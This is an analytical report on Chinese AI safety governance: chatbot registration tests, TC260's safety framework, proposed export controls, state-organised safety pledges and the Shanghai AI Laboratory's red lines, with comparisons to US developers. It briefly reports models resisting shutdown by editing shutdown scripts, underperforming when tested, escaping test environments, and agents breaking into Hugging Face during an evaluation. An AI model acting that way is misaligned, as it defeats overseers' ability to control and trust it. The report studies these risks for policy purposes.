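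There are two reasons for doubt. The focus on applications may be a response to the chip shortage, as Luong allows, and could fade if the shortage ended. Investment figures suggest a large gap in resources. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while one estimate put investment by China's major cloud providers below $40 billion. The plans also don't determine what the most capable developers aim for. DeepSeek's founder, for example, can pursue more intelligent models whatever the adoption rate of smart phones.

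Wide use also brings dangers. A model that runs in 90% of devices exposes far more people to any flaw, and the government wants AI in power systems, hospitals and public security. Like Zhipu's customers, customers in these sectors have more reason to ask for reliability than for tests of severe risks.

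## Government testing, registration and release decisions

China's national plans reward developers for deploying AI, but a company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. This requirement applies to both private and state-backed developers and can delay a launch. Most of the tests concern content, not severe risks.

### How registration works

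The rules cover services that are open to the public in China and could influence public opinion. They don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. The developer applies through its provincial internet regulator and submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also try the model themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in a ChinaTalk discussion that officials get accounts and online access for this, but historically haven't asked for the model's parameters.

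TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests in a technical document of February 2024, which a national standard succeeded in November 2025. The 2024 document had these pass marks, among others:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
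| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a developer from passing the others with a model that refuses to answer anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

No official figure gives the share of tests that concern politics, but the document's quotas limit the possible range. Eight of the 31 risks fall under "core socialist values", and each needs at least 50 questions, for a total of 400. The nine kinds of discrimination need another 450, and the remaining 14 risks need 280. In a bank of 2,000 questions, that leaves 870 for the developer to distribute. Core socialist values, a category that also includes violence and obscenity, would therefore make up between 20% and 64% of the bank. Staff time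 may be even more skewed toward politics, judging by Sheehan's account of compliance work.

Registration was slowest at the start. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, two weeks after the new rules took effect. Sheehan says companies held models back for three to six months that year while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. He describes those approvals as "essentially licenses" and says the process has since become more like registration. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies still spend many hours on the paperwork, but regulators no longer routinely give them a firm refusal.

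The procedure would be of limited use against severe risks, whatever questions officials asked. Officials who test an open-weight model through an online account see it only with its safeguards in place, but someone who downloads it could run it without them. Registration also comes just before public launch, which would have been too late to prevent the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face during an evaluation.

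### What the new safety framework covers

Official guidance goes much further than the registration tests. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes several ways in which people could lose control of an AI system:

- A model refuses to shut down, and alters or disables the shutdown script so that it can finish its task.
- A model recognises that it is being tested, then deliberately does worse or hides what it has done.
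- A model gets out of its test environment and enters real systems to improve its score.
- An agent with a legitimate goal decides to launch a cyberattack in order to reach it.
- AI systems improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

Models have reportedly done the first three already. Earlier versions were more speculative. The 2024 framework said that future AI might replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The third version also calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But it describes innovation as the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as a safety risk.

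The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting of the framework, and companies and research institutes took part, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is non-binding guidance from a standards committee, not a law or a mandatory standard. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from users. The Carnegie Endowment thought the second version might preview later standards and regulations.

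Wen's first reason makes voluntary measures harder to count. A company does more than the law requires when it tests for deception because the framework mentions it. But if it does so because it expects an inspector to ask, it is complying early and will probably test only what the inspector is likely to check.

Some binding rules may follow soon. CNA reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, and that in a May 2026 policy the government told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data centre says China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Testing safeguards would help against severe risks, but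 it doesn't measure what a model can do once someone has removed those safeguards.

### Does compliance crowd out other safety work?

Registration uses up staff time, and it may also crowd out severe-risk testing by giving managers a reason to think they have tested enough. Graylin and colleagues found that developers already regard the existing rules as burdensome and give little priority to loss of control. A manager whose model has passed thousands of test questions can tell a worried customer that the government has registered it, whereas another evaluation, on pathogens for example, would cost money and could only reveal problems.

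The 2024 technical document told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test, sample or pass mark for any of these risks. A developer with limited staff would naturally work on the parts of the document that did have a pass mark.

However, it isn't clear that Chinese developers had much voluntary safety work to crowd out. When registration began in 2023, their models were weak and few companies anywhere had a frontier safety framework. Graylin would have observed the same thing if developers had never taken much interest in severe risks. His evidence shows that developers do a lot of compliance work and little voluntary work, but not that the first caused the second.

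Defenders of the system reply that officials could use the same process for cyber or biological risks when they need to. Sheehan expects the regulator to "bolt cyber-related tests" onto registration, much as it recently made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code. Developers already know which office to deal with, whereas officials in the United States spent months in 2026 working out who was in charge.

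The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in China, suggests that officials can move fast. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a first warning on 5 February 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team issued a second in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a manual a week later. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely. This took about two months. But the agencies were advising users and cloud providers on a security problem they already understood, which is easier than designing a test of whether a model can plan an attack by itself.

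State testers have moved more slowly on severe risks. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and the results it published in 2025 had covered less than its original 2024 plan. Official guidance has mentioned loss of control since September 2024, but according to Sheehan, the tests required for registration still did not include cyberattacks nearly two years later.

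The reply is therefore fairly convincing for question-and-answer tests, provided the regulator can find biologists to write and mark them. It is much less convincing for tests of long autonomous tasks, which need secure environments and a lot of computing power. Required tests might also make the public safer even if developers did no more voluntary safety work than before.

Better evidence could come from three places:

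- **Firms outside registration.** Some Chinese developers sell only to businesses or only abroad. If registration crowds out other work, these firms should do more severe-risk testing than registered firms of similar size and capability.
- **The first required cyber test.** If firms cut back their biological testing when it arrives, that would support crowding out. If they reuse the new tools and staff for biology, the requirement has helped.
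- **The delay before a test.** If the dangers in the third framework become registration tests within a year, the machinery is as adaptable as its defenders say.

The first comparison would need care because firms that sell abroad also face foreign customers and courts. The second is the most useful because it follows the same firms before and after a change. However, the firms would have to disclose their testing budgets or let outsiders see them.

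### The July talks on stricter review

In summer 2026 Chinese officials began to consider whether some models should stay inside China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) dates the first closed-door talks to June. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models for domestic use only.

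Wall Street Journal reporters Huang and Li learned in July that the measures under discussion included a stricter review before launch. If the review found sensitive technology in a model, officials could make the developer postpone its release or keep it from certain users, such as foreign organisations. Reuters also reported proposals to make stealing or leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law and to restrict funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

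Officials had several motives. They worried that adversaries could use shared technology against China, and Western labs had already adopted some Chinese methods for using computing power more efficiently. They were also following policy in the United States, which had just barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Huang and Li write that the American restrictions reinforced the idea among Chinese regulators that governments need tight control over powerful AI to prevent its misuse in cyberwarfare and bioweapons development.

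The trigger that officials discussed, "sensitive technology", fits the first two motives better than the last. The term could cover a clever training method in a harmless model, and a review limited to valuable secrets would delay that model. The same review would allow the release of a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens if it contained no technology that a foreign lab would want to copy.

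That same month, lab managers told Graylin they felt no pressure to close their models. He offers three possible explanations: the labs had not heard about the plan, officials disagreed about it, or the plan was narrower than a general move away from open models. The first is hard to reconcile with reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part in the talks. The third is consistent with what officials published in October.

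### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. Some entries protect Chinese inventions, some protect the state, and some could keep dangerous tools from criminals.

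| Technology | Proposed rule | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence | Protecting technology |
| Models trained on "core data", a highly sensitive class of national data | Ban | National security |
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | Ban | National security and preventing misuse |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence | National security and preventing misuse |
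| Specified genetic modification of pathogens (in the biomedical part of the list) | Ban | Preventing misuse |

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes most of the AI entries, and Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the pathogen ban. The aims in the table are a matter of judgement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) also places frontier models among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, but points out that Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as part of national security. The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its reason, and its spokesperson says in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

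The entry on frontier models has little to do with misuse, because none of its three conditions measures the harm a model could do. It applies to a model that meets any one of them: at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceed the second, but a developer could stay under it by making its next model slightly smaller.

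The third condition might penalise good safety work, although the ministry presents the rule as a safety measure. According to ChinaTalk, a model counts as world-leading if it ranks in the top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, use, training efficiency and "safety performance". A developer could therefore need an export licence solely because its model did very well on a public ranking of safety. This is probably an accident of drafting, and few companies would make a model less safe to avoid applying for a licence.

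### How open-weight models fit in

China's draft AI export controls would still allow most open-weight releases. They don't cover technology that is already public, and the Ministry of Commerce has promised automatic licences for open-source work, which would let companies export it once they have registered the export. Foreign users could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company that owned the servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

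One part of the announcement took effect at once and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce. This is separate from registering a chatbot with the internet regulator. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the export registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The ministry had announced the requirement only six days earlier, so officials can't have examined the models for long.

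ChinaTalk describes a form with questions about the recipient, the user, the end use and the level of secrecy. These questions suit a sale to one foreign company but make little sense for an open-weight model, which anyone can download for any purpose. Safety reviewers would ask what the developer had tested and what happened when testers removed the safeguards.

The framework from China's TC260 says that users can strip the safety mechanisms from open models and that developers can't repair every copy afterwards. Concordia AI reports that two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models and place them in three risk tiers. The most restrictive tier would cover very capable models that could do serious harm if misused. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may adopt tiers.

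For now, China gains a lot from open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on expensive American rivals. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to the consultancy Trivium China. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology research, thinks only a major security incident could change the government's mind. If she is right, the state would tighten its policy only after an open model had done serious damage, when copies of it would already be widespread.

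The consultation closed on 15 November, but the rules were still unsettled at the end of the year. Akin wrote in late November that it was still unclear which technologies would be controlled and which activities companies must register. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes to the list as a proposal.

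### What state-ordered restraint does to a firm's own

The delays of 2023 are the best example of the Chinese state ordering restraint. Companies waited at about the same time, so none of them lost the domestic market to a rival that had ignored the order. This supports the argument that a central authority can slow a race that no firm would leave on its own. However, the companies were waiting for rules mainly about content. Once the rules were ready, they launched without having to show that their models were free of dangerous capabilities.

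A similar power could support firms that want to be careful. Sheehan expects that if a Chinese model suddenly became as good at hacking as Mythos, the government would use it first to repair its own systems, then let selected companies do the same, and allow a wider release later. A developer that thought its model was dangerous could then go to the regulator without losing the market to competitors, as long as the regulator restricted them too.

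That depends on developers reporting what they find, but the prospect of a delay gives them a reason not to look. In an invented example, a company that reports a dangerous result must wait three months, while a company that skips the test must wait twelve if officials discover the danger themselves. Skipping the test then gives a shorter expected delay whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. To remove this incentive, officials would need either a good chance of finding dangers themselves or a much shorter delay for companies that come forward. Officials with online access to a model and a list of questions about content probably have a low chance of finding a hidden cyber capability.

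The draft export rules may also discourage restraint. ChinaTalk points out that they exempt anything already public, which gives a company an incentive to release a large model before the rules are final. The promised automatic licences weaken that incentive, but companies can't be sure what the final terms will be. A developer that held its model back for extra tests would be taking a risk that less careful competitors avoided by releasing early.

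State restraint can also replace a firm's own caution if managers come to think that anything officials allow must be safe. There is little direct evidence of this so far. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. No published rule required this, which suggests that state review had not removed the company's own caution. But Zhipu had taken part in talks about postponed releases a few months earlier, and it may have been trying to show officials that they didn't need to impose a delay.

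Keeping China's most capable models at home would also mean that fewer outsiders could find safety problems in them and that developers had fewer foreign customers to reassure. One safety problem appeared in August 2026, when Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, CNA reports. The October draft mostly avoids these effects because it does not restrict online access or open release, but the domestic-only option that officials discussed in the summer would cause them.

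## Safety pledges organised by the state

Besides testing models and considering limits on their release, the Chinese state has encouraged developers to sign safety pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies signed one that a ministry's research institute helped organise. Far more Chinese firms signed this pledge than the international one made in Seoul seven months earlier, but the December pledge committed them to less. As far as public records show, none of the Chinese firms that signed the Seoul pledge has published the safety framework it promised.

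### Who organised and signed the pledges

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government had already recommended the central idea in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and to be ready to pause if the right safeguards weren't in place. Sixteen developers signed the commitments at the summit, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and four more signed later.

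Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others, and he doesn't take their absence as proof that they weren't interested. MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three.

China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched its own *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* on 24 December 2024 with CAICT, the ministry's think tank. The pledge's 17 signatories include seven of China's nine leading commercial developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. Moonshot and StepFun did not sign. The other signatories include Huawei, 01.AI and two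 state-owned telecom groups.

### Comparing the Seoul and Chinese texts

Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, because their wording is similar and sometimes identical. Both contain promises about red-teaming, transparency and internal safety management. They differ most on what a company must do when a test goes badly.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
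|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the threshold | Nothing |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations | Red-team models before release or update; check reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
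| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and explain how the company carries it out, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Reporting | Share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including the home government | Report weaknesses in infrastructure, to an unspecified recipient |
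| Open models | No separate clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model parameters | Encrypt data, control access, watch for poisoned training data, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents |

Suppose a developer finds before launch that its model gives novices real help with growing a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, it should already have decided how much help is too much. It must add safeguards until the risk falls below that level, and if it can't, it must not release the model. Under the Chinese commitments, it must have a process for reducing risks and tell the public about potential dangers. It could arguably do both and still release the model with a warning in the documentation.

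A "baseline" could serve as a threshold, but a company could set baselines for wrong answers or leaked user data and none for weapons. The Chinese text doesn't mention biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. It mentions loss of control only as a subject for research, in a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

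The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul text on ordinary security. A company that watches for poisoned training data and tests its own servers is harder to sabotage, whatever its models can do. The Chinese text also has a clause on open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. This clause could matter a great deal in China, where many developers publish their models' parameters, but each company decides which measures are appropriate.

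Governments have a larger formal role in the Seoul text than in the Chinese pledge, because companies that sign it promise to share sensitive details with them. Chinese officials have less need for such a promise, because they can ask for information during registration or summon a company's managers.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. They were Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and another think tank under CAICT's parent ministry.

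*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the Association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The subject gained standing in China after senior Chinese experts took part in the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. When Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts wanted a body that could deal with them. The Association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

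The Association's main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the Association itself doesn't. In late 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. By then, an official of the NDRC, the state planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government supported the Association. Singer and colleagues think this support probably comes more from China's wish to take part in global discussions than from fear of catastrophic risks.

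The Association released a revised version of the Chinese pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The first five commitments stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The sixth now covers the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define, and no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and the exchange of good practice.

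The revision still lacks the early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks that the Association's founding document calls for. Its organisers knew about these risks. At its release session, the head of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers may have accepted a vaguer text to keep so many companies participating.

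Concordia AI counts five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of frontier models. Whether DeepSeek stayed is more important, and the sources appear to disagree. AI Frontiers reports that it was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, whereas Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts could be true if the pledge's website kept the names of everyone who had signed either version, but neither source explains the difference.

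If DeepSeek did drop out, it suffered no obvious punishment, since state funds invested in it the following year. That would suggest that a famous company, at least, was free to refuse. Dropping out wouldn't tell us much about DeepSeek's safety work, because a company can test carefully without signing a pledge.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines

The most detailed Chinese safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a system of yellow and red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It grew out of the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law". *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024) proposed the lines as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while one above it would need stricter tests and stronger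 safeguards.

Version 1.0, from July 2025, covered seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical harm
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these lines, partly with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. No model crossed a red line, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either, but most did for persuasion. In February 2026 the laboratory updated its tests and added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026).

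Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Evaluators place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green-zone models can go ahead with standard measures, while yellow-zone models need safeguards such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests.

Adopters of the framework are hard to find. According to a Tsinghua University web page, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), but the page names none of them. No leading Chinese company has publicly committed to the framework. The laboratory can test companies' models and publish the results, which gives the companies free information about their products, but it can't make them delay a release.

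### A version for open-weight models

Many of the yellow-zone safeguards work only while a developer controls access to its model. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu published a companion document for models that anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that developers should judge such a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves on release day. Attackers can often undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, so developers should try to strip out the safeguards themselves and then test what remains.

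An open-weight model should also count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one. A closed model with some ability to find software flaws might stay in the green zone because its developer can block suspicious users, but the same model could belong in the yellow zone if its developer planned to publish the parameters. Tse and colleagues would allow restricted access or a staged release for models in the yellow zone and suspend the release of any model in the red zone.

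These thresholds are not numerical. Developers are to make an overall judgement about where people will use the model, what it can do, who might use it in an attack and how well society could cope. An outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had judged wrongly. Measuring risk against society's ability to cope is also a problem for open-weight models, because they reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

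Tse and colleagues also recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified evaluation for those well below that level. This is reasonable because a model adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones, so a Chinese developer could often argue for lighter testing.

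The document came out while the government was still working on its export rules, and it begins with a long account of the benefits of openness. Zhipu may have hoped to avoid stricter rules, as with the staged release of GLM-5.3, but that motive wouldn't make the recommendations less useful.

### Why a laboratory moved before the large firms

The Shanghai AI Laboratory risks less by publishing red lines than Alibaba or Tencent would. It has government support and doesn't depend on selling its models, so a rule that delayed a release would do it little harm. It also gets credit for safety research. At the 2025 conference, the NDRC official singled out the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example. A commercial developer that published red lines would give customers, rivals and regulators a written standard to hold against it, and few of its customers seem to be asking for one.

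The large firms publish on the kinds of safety that customers, such as banks choosing a cloud provider, ask about. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists papers by Huawei on system security and privacy, Baidu on secure AI infrastructure, Alibaba on the security of its model platform, and Tencent on the safety and ethics of large models. The report cites the Shanghai framework in its discussion of academic research, separately from company practice.

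State backing can't be the whole explanation, because TII in Abu Dhabi had it too and published no safety framework. Concordia AI may have made more difference, since it co-wrote both the Shanghai framework and the one with Zhipu. As a small organisation with expertise in foreign safety frameworks, it could have supplied knowledge that both the laboratory and the company lacked. If so, it would be more useful to know why Alibaba and Tencent haven't worked with a similar partner, but there is no public explanation.

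### What a signature reveals

The Chinese pledge is legally voluntary, since it has no penalties. But the invited companies also need the ministry's goodwill, so their managers might find it awkward to refuse. State backing can therefore raise the number of signatures while making each one weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose that ten out of twenty developers are serious about severe risks. Without any pressure, six of the serious developers and two of the others sign a pledge, so 75% of the signatories are serious. If a ministry's institute then invites all twenty to sign, perhaps all ten serious developers do, along with nine of the others. Only 53% of the 19 signatories are now serious, slightly more than the 50% among all twenty developers.

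We can't tell how much of this happened in China, because the two pledges differ in content as well as in who organised them. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge may have felt pressure from the ministry, or it may have preferred a pledge with no thresholds and no duty to halt. We also learned little about Zhipu or MiniMax from their signing the Seoul pledge.

The best argument for state-convened pledges is that they can turn into rules. Singer notes that the Alliance organised work on an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which helped form the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects this to happen again has good reason to sign, because it can prepare early and perhaps influence the rule. The public may also benefit, but more from the regulation than from the pledge. Even if the current text became law unchanged,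 developers would have no duty to stop.

### What the signatories have done since

A state body can also follow up on promises. CAICT asked the signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. CAICT was asking about practices beyond the pledge's wording.

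By July 2025 the pledge's website had published short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and uninformative about individual companies. An outsider can't use them to check whether, for example, Baidu has a team working on biological risks. CAICT may have received fuller answers in private, and officials could learn from those, but customers and independent researchers can't hold companies to those answers without seeing them.

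Compliance with the Seoul pledge is easier to check, because signatories had to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed frameworks for five American developers but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business. Of these three, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge.

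*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. All twelve signed the Seoul pledge, and none is Chinese. METR (2025) notes that IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the pledge. On this more generous count, 14 of the 17 signatories from outside China published something, compared with none of the three from China. Three companies are too few for firm conclusions, but the difference is large.

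A published framework can still give the company that wrote it a lot of discretion. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Because of the word "uniquely", the promise might not cover a dangerous model if criminals could get the same help from another one. Even so, outsiders can read and criticise this rule, which they can't do with an unpublished framework.

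Zhipu has since come closest to keeping its promise, with its staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then gave more users access online and published the full parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. The Seoul signatories promised this sort of caution, but Tse and colleagues don't give the results of the evaluations or say which result would have stopped the release.

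The November document doesn't fulfil the Seoul pledge either, although Zhipu employees helped to write it. It makes recommendations to developers in general, and Zhipu hasn't committed to following them. It also sets aside loss of control, because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. Zhipu could fix most of this by adopting the recommendations as company policy and publishing its own thresholds. It would then be the first Chinese signatory known to have kept its Seoul pledge, well over a year after the deadline.

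## How voluntary practice holds up in market-based firms

American developers published the kind of safety framework that Zhipu and MiniMax only promised. No law required this, and the developers could abandon their commitments. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competition. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give up two limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits despite the heavy pressure from the state.

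### Where the American frameworks came from

In Anthropic's case, the founders' beliefs seem to have mattered most. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before any rival had one, which is harder to explain by imitation or customer demand than by belief. In its later lawsuit against the government, it argued that giving up limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", though a company would be likely to say that in court.

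The other large developers had more outside encouragement. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. These dates fit government encouragement and imitation at least as well as they fit conviction, though conviction may have played a part at both companies.

Staff also pressed for safeguards. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks and to let employees raise concerns anonymously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains promises on both points. We can't tell whether the letter influenced those promises, but a company that competes for a few hundred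 specialists has good reason to take their concerns seriously.

There is less evidence that customers or investors asked for voluntary safety practices. When the government acted against Anthropic in 2026, both groups added to the pressure on the company, at least in the short run. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed, and that investors raised similar concerns.

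### The 2023 White House commitments

Expected regulation probably did more to get the rest of the industry to adopt voluntary safety practices. In July 2023, while Congress was holding hearings on AI and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the White House announced voluntary commitments that included testing models before release and protecting unreleased ones. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

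*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

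These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero on it if it published nothing, and companies have the best reason to say little about security. Apple also joined a year late. According to the study, the vague wording of the commitments made scoring harder. The White House also never set up a way to monitor them. The Chinese pledge of December 2024 was monitored slightly better, since CAICT at least asked the signatories what they had done.

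### What replaced Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

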